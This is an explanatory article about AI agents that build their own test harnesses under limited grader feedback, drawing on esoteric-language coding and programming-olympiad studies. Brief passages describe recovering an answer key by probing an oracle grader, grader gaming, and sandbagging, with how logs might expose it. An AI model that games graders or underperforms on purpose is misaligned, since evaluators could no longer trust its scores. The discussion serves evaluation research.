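# AI agents that build their own test harnesses when evaluation feedback is scarce

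## What a private test harness is and why agents build one

A private test harness is a test suite, simulator, data split or scoring script that an AI agent builds for itself to predict how someone else will grade its work. An AI agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results. It runs inside a program called the agent scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and a work loop. The grader is a hidden evaluator if the agent cannot see its tests, data or scoring rule. Many benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, keep their graders hidden because an agent that could read the grading tests could write out the answers.

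Suppose an agent has to write a program that reads a railway timetable and prints the fastest route between two stations. Ten hidden tests decide whether the program is correct. The agent may submit three times, and each submission returns only the number of tests the program passed. The agent can also run anything it likes on its own computer, as often as it likes. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) set agents a three-submission limit of this kind in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*.

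The agent's submission budget is three. A count out of ten can take eleven values, so three submissions give the agent at most about ten bits of information. They never show which test failed or why. A run on the agent's own computer shows the full output and any error message, and doesn't use a submission. So the agent writes a second program, slow but simple, that tries every possible route. The agent then generates a few thousand small random timetables and compares the two programs' answers. They disagree whenever a train arrives after midnight. The agent fixes that before using a submission.

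The slow program, the random timetables and the script that compares the answers make up a private test harness. The share of timetables on which the two programs agree is a proxy score, distinct from the hidden evaluator's score. Fidelity is how closely the harness agrees with the hidden evaluator. A false pass is work that passes the harness but fails the hidden evaluator.

The word "harness" has other uses, which cause confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces it from the tack of a draught horse to the test harness in software engineering, the evaluation harness in machine learning, and finally the "agent harness", another name for the agent scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) uses the word to mean the scaffold, so its title is not about whether agents need tests.

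### Supplied tests, private tests and the real grader

Evaluators often supply some tests with a task, such as example inputs with their correct answers. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has provided such tests alongside its hidden ones. If a program's output disagrees with a supplied test, the program is wrong. But these tests are usually few, and an agent can overfit to them by tuning its work to those cases without improving on others. A lower score on the hidden tests does not prove overfitting, because the hidden tests may just be harder. To check, one would have to run both sets of tests on work that was not tuned to either.

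Tests that the agent writes are not authoritative, because the agent also decided what the right answer was. When the code and a private test disagree, the agent has to work out which one is wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) examines test suites that coding agents write from a specification (the written description of what a program should do) and lists several causes of faulty tests. The agent may misread a sentence, require an exact value that the specification leaves open, or write a test whose result depends on timing. Sometimes the specification itself is incomplete or misleading.

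A submission budget limits how often an agent can use the real grader. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an "oracle" tool that scores a submission against the true test labels, and warns that an agent could use it to search for the answer instead of checking its approach. For example, if an exam has 100 questions with four options each and the grader returns the number of correct answers, an agent can change one answer at a time and watch the count. It can recover the whole answer key this way in about 200 submissions, without understanding any of the questions. It can't do this with a private harness, however many times it runs it, because the harness doesn't contain the answer key.

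### The forms a harness takes

Every private harness rests on guesses about the hidden evaluator, and the guesses differ with the form.

| Form | What the agent does with it | What the agent has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with answers it worked out itself | Which inputs the evaluator tries, what it expects, and how strictly it compares spacing, rounding or order |
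| Brute-force checker | Compares a fast program with a slow, simple one on many small inputs | Whether the evaluator reads the task the same way, how large its inputs are, and how much time it allows |
| Simulator | Rehearses actions in a program that imitates the real environment | The rules of the environment, including any it has not yet met |
| Validation split | Sets aside part of the training data and compares candidate solutions on it | Whether the hidden data resemble the rows set aside, and which scoring formula applies |
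| Model of a judge | Predicts the score that a person or a language model would give | What the judge values, and how steady its verdicts are |

A brute-force checker catches slips in the code well, but it can't catch a misunderstanding of the task, because the same agent wrote both the checker and the solution. A validation split uses real answers, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is correct, but the score can mislead if the agent divides the data badly. Suppose a medical task's hidden data come from hospitals that are absent from the training data. If the agent sets aside patients at random, patients from the same hospitals end up on both sides of the split and the proxy score comes out too high. Setting aside whole hospitals gives a more accurate proxy score with no extra effort.

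The rows that the agent sets aside are a validation set, which it uses to compare candidate solutions. A held-out set is only for computing the final score, not for building or choosing a solution. The two sets differ only in their use, so once an agent has chosen between two models by their scores on some rows, those rows are no longer held out.

### What filtering gains

Even an imperfect harness can help an agent pick out correct programs. Suppose that one candidate program in five is correct, and that the harness passes 95% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, 19 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass. A candidate that passes is therefore correct about 70% of the time (19/27), compared with 20% for an untested candidate.

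If errors are independent, three filtered submissions all fail with probability 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30, or a little under 3%, so the agent succeeds about 97% of the time. With three unfiltered submissions, it succeeds 49% of the time. Filtering takes more local work, because the agent has to write about eleven candidates, on average, to find three that pass.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula for a single submission. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, *s* the chance that it is accepted, and *N* the number of candidates. If the agent submits one accepted candidate at random, and having none to submit counts as a failure, its chance of success is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). In the example, *a* is 0.19 and *s* is 0.27. Five candidates give a 56% chance of success and twenty give 70%. More candidates add almost nothing after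 that, because the chance cannot exceed *a*/*s*. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made the same point about unit tests. Drawing more samples does not lower the chance that a wrong one passes, so false passes limit the success rate however much computing the agent uses.

A better harness raises the ceiling, but rejecting more wrong candidates helps far more than passing more correct ones. If the example harness passed every correct candidate instead of 95% of them, the ceiling would rise from 70% to 71%. If it passed 2% of wrong candidates instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 92%. The ceiling is lower on harder problems. When only one candidate in fifty is correct, just 16% of the candidates that pass the original harness are correct, because there are so many more wrong candidates that can pass by mistake. An agent therefore needs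 its strictest tests on the problems where it is least likely to be right.

### When the tests share the mistake

All of this assumes that errors are independent, and often they are not. One reason is that tasks differ. An average of one correct candidate in five could mean that the agent always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In that case, three submissions succeed on at most a fifth of the tasks, with or without a harness, because there are no correct candidates to select for the other tasks.

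The more awkward reason is that the solution and the tests can share a misreading of the task. In the timetable task, "fastest" might mean the earliest arrival, while the agent takes it to mean the least time spent on trains. The fast program, the slow program and every expected answer then contain the same error, so the two programs agree on thousands of random timetables and the proxy score is perfect. If the agent writes a candidate that follows the intended meaning, the harness rejects it.

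In the formula, a misreading raises the pass rate of wrong candidates and lowers that of correct ones. Once the two rates are equal, passing the tests no longer indicates whether a candidate is correct, and the chance that at least one of three submissions is correct falls to 49%, the same as without tests. If the misreading swaps the rates in the example, so that 95% of wrong candidates and 10% of correct ones pass, a passing candidate is correct less than 3% of the time. The chance that at least one of three submissions is correct is then about 7%, much worse than without tests.

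When a language model writes both the code and the tests, the two can agree with each other and both be wrong. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) call one way this happens error propagation. A model bases each word it writes on the text already in its context, so if it writes faulty code first, it derives the tests partly from the fault. An agent can reduce the risk by writing its tests from the specification before it writes any code, but this doesn't help if it misreads the same sentence of the specification both times. Repeating a check is also a weak remedy. Iyengar models repeated checks as correlated, reasoning that an answer that has fooled a judge once is likely to fool that judge again, and other judges too.

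Outside evidence, such as a supplied example or a real submission, can expose a misreading that the program and the harness share. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance that it has misread the task. If it has, nothing that passes its harness is correct. If it hasn't, a passing candidate is correct 70% of the time, as before. After one failed submission the chance of a misreading rises to 27%, and after two it is 56%. At that point the agent should reread the task description before writing more code. A submission tests the harness as well as the program, which is a good reason not to use all three on small variations of one idea.

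### What selection does to a score

Many evaluators give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the agent keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score. That score tends to be too high, even when no single measurement is biased. Suppose an agent has trained 20 equally good models, and its proxy score for each contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly the noise in testing a model that is right 80% of the time on 400 rows of data. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is.

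Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. An executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value is, on average, disappointed by the result. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. For 16, it is 1.77, according to Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, so the effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. It shrinks when the options differ in true value. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures, which had understated the problem.

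With 20 equally good models, the agent's choice doesn't affect the quality of the result, but the agent overestimates that quality and may stop work too soon. When the models differ, noise also makes it choose badly. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, the model with the best proxy score appears 5.3 points better than average, but half of that lead, about 2.6 points, is real. Choosing by true score would give a model 3.7 points above average. Brilliantov and colleagues call choosing by the agent's own validation score self-selection, and choosing by the hidden score, which the agent never sees, oracle selection. The selection gap is the difference between the hidden scores that the two methods reach, here 1.1 points. The researchers measured such gaps on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions.

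### Noise and bias

The international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines two kinds of measurement error. Random error, commonly called noise, varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Systematic error, commonly called bias, stays constant or varies predictably.

Repeating runs and averaging the scores reduces noise but not bias. If the agent trains and scores each of its 20 equally good models four times and averages the results, independent noise falls from 2 points to 1, and the winning score overstates the model's true performance by 1.9 points instead of 3.7. But a harness that ignores the evaluator's time limit overrates slow programs however many times it runs, and averaging makes the wrong score look more reliable.

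*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, from data noise, which depends on which questions the test happens to contain. Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction noise. If an agent keeps scoring its models on the same 400 rows, the data noise from those rows recurs every time and so behaves like a bias, although fresh rows would reduce it.

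If the harness scores every candidate five points too high, the ranking is still right and the agent still submits its best work. Hu and Tang divide noise in a similar way, into a part that all candidates share, which moves their scores up or down together, and a part specific to each candidate, which affects which one the agent selects. The 3.7-point figure above is for the case where all the noise is specific to each candidate. Twenty models scored on the same rows would share some of the noise, so the curse would be milder.

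The most dangerous errors in a harness are those that favour some candidates over others, and a long search tends to select for them. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, compares this selection to minimising training loss, with true quality as the held-out test, because the more attempts a system ranks by proxy, the more likely it is that the top one's score is inflated. If the errors come from noise, the agent can rescore the winner on fresh data. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this method to leaderboards, picking the winner on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Rescoring removes the bias that comes from picking the top score, but it does not recover a better candidate that the agent has already discarded. If the harness measures something different from the evaluator, rescoring with the same harness will repeat the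 error, even on fresh data.

### Four questions about the practice

Arithmetic can't show how often real agents get the benefit and how often they get the curse, but experiments and competitions from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on four related questions. One is whether agents that build a harness submit correct work more often, even though writing tests takes time away from the solution. Another is whether they overfit, in which case the proxy score would keep rising after the hidden score had stopped.

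The submission budget also affects which ability a benchmark measures. In the filtering example, the agent without a harness would need 17 submissions to match what the other agent achieves with three. The same two agents would therefore score nearly equally on a benchmark that allowed 20 submissions, but almost 50 points apart on one that allowed three.

Evaluation gaming means raising a measured score without improving the ability or work being measured. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it "grader gaming" when a model exploits a gap in an automated scoring system to score highly without doing the task as intended. Building tests from the task description is not gaming, just as taking a practice exam is not cheating. But an agent that can predict a grader well is also better able to notice what the grader doesn't check.

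The same skill is relevant to sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. An agent with an accurate proxy could aim for a low score as precisely as for a high one. But a low score could just as easily come from a poor harness, bad luck or stopping early. The agent's test logs may help distinguish sandbagging from these other causes, for instance if they show that it submitted a candidate despite having another with a much better proxy score.

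## Unfamiliar programming languages with three submissions per problem

The three-submission limit in the timetable example comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They gave six coding agents 80 short problems in each of four esoteric languages, which are deliberately awkward and which almost nobody uses for real work. As in that example, the agents could run code locally as often as they liked. A submission counted as a solution only if it passed all six hidden tests.

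The difficulty comes from the languages, since the problems are easy. They are taken from an earlier benchmark, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), and range from adding two numbers to converting Roman numerals. Four leading models each solved 79 or 80 of the 80 problems when they answered in Python or JavaScript.

Each agent worked through the problems in a fixed order and couldn't go back to a finished one. Its files stayed in place, so it could reuse a tool from problem 4 on problem 40. The instructions told agents to make up their own test inputs and not to submit untested code. The experiment can therefore show how well agents do when they have to build a private harness, but not whether they would build one unprompted.

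### A sum in Brainfuck

Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has eight single-character commands and no variables or functions. A program works on a long row of cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0. A pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Square brackets repeat the commands between them while the current cell is not zero.

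Sharma and Chopra give this example of a model's first attempt at adding two numbers:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The program reads one character into the first cell and the next character into the second. The loop adds the second cell's value to the first, one unit at a time, and the last command prints the result. Given the input "5 7", the program reads only the "5" and the space. Computers store characters as numbers, with 53 for "5" and 32 for a space, so the program adds 53 and 32 and prints character 85, which is the letter U.

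Problem E04, the fourth of the 80, requires a program that recognises minus signs, builds numbers out of digits, handles sums above 255 and turns the answer back into digits. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had written its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, none longer than 115 characters. For E04 it submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and the resulting 24,500 characters passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

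The Python file tracks the pointer's position and each cell's contents. The agent can then ask for an operation such as "copy this cell to that one", and Python writes the arrows and plus signs. The file stores each decimal digit of a number in its own cell and the sign in another, so large numbers no longer overflow. Opus used it for the rest of the session. GPT-5.4 xhigh, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, wrote a generator with much the same structure.

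E04 is weaker evidence for generators than it looks. In a log from a session with looser rules, the failed first program for E04 also came from a Python generator, which stored each number in a single cell. The successful program has 24,500 characters in both accounts, so they may describe the same session, with the failed program mislabelled in one of them. Either way, the agent changed how it stored numbers between the two submissions, and that change alone could explain the pass.

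### What the agents had to guess

A private harness can run the program incorrectly, expect the wrong answers or try the wrong inputs. The agents here could run programs correctly because they had the same interpreter (the software that runs the code) as the hidden evaluator, with the same limit of ten million steps. They could also produce expected answers easily by solving the problem in Python, then compare the outputs, as with a brute-force checker. They mainly had to guess which inputs to try.

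The hidden inputs for E04 were "5 7", "-3 10", "0 0", "100 200", "-50 -25" and "999 1". Only "5 7" and "0 0" avoid both minus signs and numbers above 255. In the log with looser rules, the failed program passed two of the six tests, and Opus then blamed overflow and negative numbers. If Opus had tested the program first, as the instructions required, it probably tried only small positive numbers, which would make the program a false pass. This is an inference from the score.

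The same mistake is possible on other problems. In one, the program must decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and one of the six tests is an empty string, for which the right answer is "yes". A program that fails only that test gets no credit. In Befunge-98, another of the four languages, the command that prints a number also prints a space after it. Sharma and Chopra compare outputs byte for byte, so a private test that ignores extra spaces could pass a program that the evaluator rejects.

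Weaker agents often edited the program repeatedly, tried one example and submitted. This worked on trivial problems but tended to fail on the hidden edge cases. It is the clearest sign of false passes in the study, which describes the pattern from the logs but doesn't count how often it occurred. The logs record every local run and every submission, so a count for each agent should be possible.

Sharma and Chopra had released the tests publicly with the benchmark, but the tests were hidden from the agents. The rules forbade agents from reading test files, and each agent worked in an isolated folder.

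### From 11% to nearly 100%

The other three languages are awkward in different ways. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move across it in four directions. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays, with the arithmetic in the dialogue. The table gives the number of problems each agent solved out of 80, and the mean as a percentage.

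| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

These gaps are not due to luck, since Sharma and colleagues ran three separate sessions for each agent and language, and the counts never differed by more than two problems. The agent scaffold also made little difference. When the researchers moved the two strongest models to a different scaffold, each lost one or two problems per language. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real Python projects, the same six agents score within 6.6 points of each other. The Kimi row warrants some caution because the settings list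 its model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an older model from Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

The 80 results in a column are not independent, since a good tool written early helps with later problems. Opus had working decimal arithmetic from the fourth problem onwards. An agent that never gets this working will keep failing problems that involve numbers, so the difference between 64 and 12 may be due to one or two pieces of code.

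Seeing the real tests seems to be of little use to a model that can't write a program to pass them. In the earlier benchmark, Sharma and Chopra gave GPT-5.4 xhigh no tools, but after each failed attempt they showed it all six tests with the expected and actual outputs, for up to five rounds. It solved 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 79 when it worked as an agent that never saw the tests. The two set-ups differ in many ways, including the number of runs and the freedom to write Python, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a private harness.

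Tools alone were not enough for a high score either. On the March 2026 web page for *EsoLang-Bench*, the best agent result was 13.8% on Brainfuck, from OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 xhigh later reached 98.8% using Codex as its scaffold.

### Forbidding the generators

Writing generators might help agents solve problems, or it might just be something strong agents do. Sharma and colleagues tested this by making the two best agents write the esoteric languages directly. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. Both also fell sharply on Befunge-98. Generators also worked in languages other than Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77, and with Rust generators they solved 55 and 79.

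Length is one likely reason. An agent that gets one character in 10,000 wrong would write 1,884 characters without a mistake 83% of the time, but 24,500 characters only 9% of the time. A careful hand-written program would be shorter than the generated one, so the real difference is smaller. Fixes to a generator also carry over, so once the agent has corrected the code that prints a number, every later program prints numbers correctly.

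To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line and to any tool that could run a generator. An agent could still try its program on one input at a time, but it couldn't write a script to try a thousand pairs of numbers and check each sum against Python's. The losses of 37 and 50 problems therefore combine the effects of losing generators and losing test scripts, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Forbidding generators while still allowing test scripts would separate the two effects.

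On Whitespace and Shakespeare, the ban made almost no difference. The researchers say this is because agents solve problems in these languages without building a generator. But in their own log of Opus on Whitespace, the agent wrote an 84-line generator before the first problem and used it from the first submission. If both the log and the ban results are right, Opus prefers a generator on Whitespace but can manage without one. An agent's use of a tool is therefore poor evidence that it needs the tool, which is a good reason to test with a ban.

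### Advice compared with working code

If the strategy is what matters, explaining it to weaker agents should help them. Sharma and colleagues wrote a summary of Opus's approach for Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5. The Brainfuck version produced little improvement, even though it covers testing as well as generators. It recommends local tests with empty input, single digits, large values, mixed signs, sums that cancel to zero, and input with and without a final line break. That is a decent specification for a private harness, and it would have caught the failed E04 program.

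In another version of the experiment, the agents received the same advice plus a folder of helper code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions. The folder contained no solved problems or hidden tests. On Brainfuck, Sonnet rose from 12 solved problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. On Befunge-98, Sonnet rose from 64 to 78 and GPT-5.4 mini from 11 to 64. Haiku's scores stayed near zero in both languages.

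The Brainfuck folder had code for building programs, including decimal arithmetic and printing, along with some notes. The only code in the Befunge-98 folder was a small simulator that Opus had written to check its programs before submitting them. The Brainfuck gains therefore come mainly from reusing parts of the solution, while the Befunge-98 gains come from a testing tool. GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 more problems when given the simulator and some written advice.

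This is the study's best evidence that a private harness makes an agent more reliable. It is a little surprising, because the agents already had unlimited use of the official interpreter. A simulator written in Python may have been more convenient, since it can run inside a script over many inputs and an agent can change it to print the program's internal state at every step. The simulator may also have served as an example of how to write a generator. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the written advice refers to a single hidden submission and the main protocol allowed three. If the agents with the helper code had only one, the gains are more impressive than they look.

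Haiku had trouble carrying out the plan. Weaker agents in the transfer runs generally accepted the advice and often started writing a generator, but the generator produced wrong code, or the agent left out edge cases or patched the generated code by hand. Running the generator again erases those patches.

### More local runs

Sharma and colleagues also limited local runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem and compared the results with unlimited runs. Agents could use generators and still had three submissions per problem. As the limit rose, Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and Sonnet solved more in Befunge-98. Haiku solved few problems with three runs, and with no limit it still solved only 4 out of 80 in each language. Extra runs help only if the agent can use a failed run to improve its program.

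Even Opus often needed few runs. In its Brainfuck session with a limit of 30, the largest group of solved problems took three runs or fewer, and none took more than 19. Each run tries one input, so Opus often submitted after trying at most three inputs. Such a small harness may have been enough because the code for reading and printing numbers had already worked on earlier problems, which left only the new part to test.

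The counts could understate how much testing the agents did. The limit applied to the interpreter the researchers supplied, and an agent with its own simulator could presumably run the simulator as often as it liked.

Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet, so greater effort doesn't explain the gap between agents. Opus found a reusable method earlier, and later problems then took less work.

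### What three submissions are worth

A score between zero and six carries less than three bits of information. A score of two on E04 was still useful, because Opus learned from it that its own tests had missed something. Opus worked out what they had missed by reconsidering which integers a test might include.

The agents may have received more feedback than the paper suggests. Sharma and colleagues describe a count of passed tests, but they told the agents they would get a separate verdict for each hidden test: pass, wrong answer or runtime error. With six hidden tests, that allows 729 different results instead of seven, or up to 9.5 bits per submission. An agent could then see that a change had fixed one test and broken another, even though the count stayed the same.

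The researchers also tried a stricter version with at most three local runs and one submission per problem. Every agent scored lower, but their ranking stayed the same. Because both limits changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the second and third submissions.

The rule against returning to old problems also affects the scores. In the session with looser rules, Opus skipped problems it couldn't solve and came back to them after its library had grown. On several of the hardest problems, including converting Roman numerals, it went from passing none of the six tests to passing all six. Under the main rules, those problems would have counted as failures.

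## Programming contests with capped submissions

The esoteric-language experiment used easy problems and a tiny budget. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for high-school students, has much harder problems and a larger budget. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to solve three problems. They write programs in C++, which a hidden evaluator runs on secret tests. Each problem is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks. One subtask might limit the input to 100 numbers, so that a slow method is good enough, while another might allow a million.

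The IOI rules for 2026 allow 50 submissions per problem, usually no more than one a minute. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all submissions. A bad submission therefore can't lower a contestant's score, but it uses up one of the 50. Contestants see their score on every subtask. For an unsolved subtask, they also see the number of a test they did badly on and a reason, such as a wrong answer or a time-out, but never the test itself.

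### o1-ioi in 2024

The early history of AI systems at the olympiad comes from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI about models that are now long out of date. OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training on programming, called the result o1-ioi, and ran it during IOI 2024 under the 50-submission rule. Engineers designed the selection method and the model wrote the test inputs, so the harness was only partly the agent's own work. It had five steps:

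1. **Sampling.** The engineers split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. (In another place, the paper gives 10,000 per problem.)
2. **Test inputs.** The model wrote programs that generate random inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
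3. **Clustering.** The system ran all the candidates on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs were identical.
4. **Reranking.** Each program got a score from a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the model-written inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. The engineers tuned the weights by simulating contests from earlier years.
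5. **Submission.** The system cycled through the subtasks, hardest first, and submitted the top program from the top cluster. It left a subtask alone once it had full marks.

The model-written tests had inputs but no expected answers, so running a program on them showed what it printed but not whether that was right. The tests could still be used to cluster programs by their outputs. If 10,000 programs behave in only 300 different ways, one submission gives evidence about a whole cluster. Two programs that agree on 256 random inputs can still differ on a hidden test, which is presumably why a failed submission lowered a cluster's score instead of eliminating the cluster.

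The system got its expected answers from the real evaluator. Once a program had solved a subtask, its outputs on that subtask's inputs were almost certainly right, so the system rejected candidates for a larger subtask if their outputs on those inputs differed. A single successful submission supplied answers for up to 256 tests.

### Fifty submissions compared with 10,000

With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Choosing those submissions at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection method, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

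The 10,000-submission score is close to what oracle selection would achieve, because selection at that limit depends almost entirely on the evaluator's scores. The hand-built method gained 57 of the 206 points between random selection and that score, or 28%. The system mostly failed to find the gold-medal-level programs that the model had written.

Correct programs can be extremely rare, which makes them hard to find. Suppose ten of the 10,000 candidates for a problem are correct. Submitting all of them would guarantee success, but submitting 50 at random would succeed only 5% of the time. To raise that to 50%, the harness would have to discard about 13 of every 14 wrong programs without losing any correct ones, so that correct programs made up 1.4% of the pool instead of 0.1%.

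o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 395.64 on the same six problems with 50 submissions each. This was a later test and not a live entry, although the contest took place after the model's training data ended. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, with no clustering or splitting into subtasks.

That simple rule probably doesn't explain the higher score. It seems more likely that o3 wrote better programs. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested a similar rule on the IOI 2025 problems, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, below the 300.10 from random picks.

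### o3's slow second program

According to OpenAI, o3's solutions were better partly because o3 had already tested many of them. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow brute-force solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. It learned this strategy during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), without anyone programming it in. In OpenAI's published example, o3 tried ten random strings of "a"s and "b"s, each at most four letters long, and made at most 30 comparisons.

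Such small tests can work well. Suppose a task gives a shop's daily profits, and the program must find the largest total over any run of one or more consecutive days. The fast program reads the list once and keeps a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it drops below zero. It also records the highest total so far, starting from zero, and prints it at the end. The slow program adds up every possible run.

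On the list 4, −6, 5, 2, both programs print 7. On −3, −1, −2, the slow program correctly prints −1, but the fast one prints 0, though no run adds up to 0. The bug shows only when every number is negative. If the agent draws three whole numbers at random between −5 and 5, all three are negative about 9% of the time, so a hundred lists will almost certainly reveal the bug. With 20 numbers per list, they are all negative about once in seven million lists. Short inputs are quick to check and more likely to hit this kind of edge case.

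Now suppose the days also repeat in a cycle, so a run can continue from the last day to the first, but the agent overlooks that sentence in the task. For the list 5, −9, 4, the right answer is 9 (4 from the last day plus 5 from the first), but both programs print 5. Once the agent has fixed the bug with all-negative lists, the two programs will agree on every list, because neither checks runs that wrap around. Testing on short lists also can't show whether the fast program is fast enough for a million numbers.

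*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* doesn't report how often o3's brute-force check caught a bug, or what o3 would have scored without it. The 183-point difference between o3 and o1-ioi at 50 submissions doesn't measure what the check adds, because the two models were also trained differently.

### How often self-made tests are wrong

*CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did count the errors. Its agent scaffold for contest problems first runs a program on the problem's public tests. If the program passes, the scaffold has the model write up to 32 more inputs and 16 brute-force solvers. An output becomes the expected answer if at least nine of the 16 solvers agree on it.

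The researchers checked these tests on 117 programs that had passed the public tests:

| | Passed the self-made tests | Failed the self-made tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the hidden evaluator | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong according to the hidden evaluator | 11 | 40 |

The tests reduced the share of wrong programs from 44% to 19%, but 11 wrong programs still passed. More surprisingly, 19 correct programs failed, which should happen only if something is wrong with the test. Perhaps most of the solvers misread the problem in the same way, which voting can't fix, or the problem had several valid answers and the test accepted only one.

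These tests are much weaker than those assumed in the earlier filtering calculation, as they passed 71% of correct programs and 22% of wrong ones. If an agent had one program per problem and submitted only those that passed, it would solve 47 problems instead of 66. Filtering with these tests helps only if a wrong submission has a serious downside or the agent can replace a rejected program with a better one. With 50 penalty-free submissions, it makes more sense to use such tests to decide what to submit first than to reject programs.

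Wang and colleagues also bounded the probability of a false admission, in which the agent accepts a wrong program. The bound is *ρ* × e^(−*I*), where *ρ* is an upper bound on the chance that a program is wrong and has survived the earlier checks, and *I* is the strength of the evidence from the tests. They estimated *I* at 1.00, which means that at most 37% of wrong programs get through. The observed share was 22% (11 of 51), and the bound is higher to allow for the small sample.

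Over several rounds of revision, the agent either accepts a correct program first, accepts a wrong one first, or accepts nothing. The chance that it accepts a correct program first is therefore the chance that it doesn't accept a wrong one first, minus the chance that it accepts nothing. For the full agent over five rounds, the researchers put these chances at no less than 79.5% and no more than 54.1%, respectively, so the agent should succeed at least 25.4% of the time. It solved 33.9% of problems on another benchmark, *ICPC-Eval*. The guarantee depends on new problems being similar to the 166 used for calibration, so it wouldn't cover a contest with a new style of problem.

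On 167 contest problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, the agent raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat's Pass@1 from 25.8% to 48.5%, a gain of 38 problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by a single final program. When the researchers added the agent's parts one at a time, running the public tests accounted for 30 of the 38. A tool for checking hunches with short programs added one, tests the agent wrote itself added three, and a memory of past repairs added four.

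A difference of three problems out of 167 could easily be luck. The self-made tests also could not help on about 30% of the problems, because the agent failed to produce any usable tests for them. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with o1-ioi on Codeforces, a contest website that rates its players. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating from 1807 to 2092, and the rest of the selection method raised it only to 2214. Supplied tests take little effort to use and have correct answers, so it isn't surprising that they account for most of the improvement.

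A better model can also make up for a missing harness. DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner solved 58.1% of the same 167 problems without CP-Agent. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, GLM-5.2, scored 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro with one program per problem, though perhaps on a different selection of problems.

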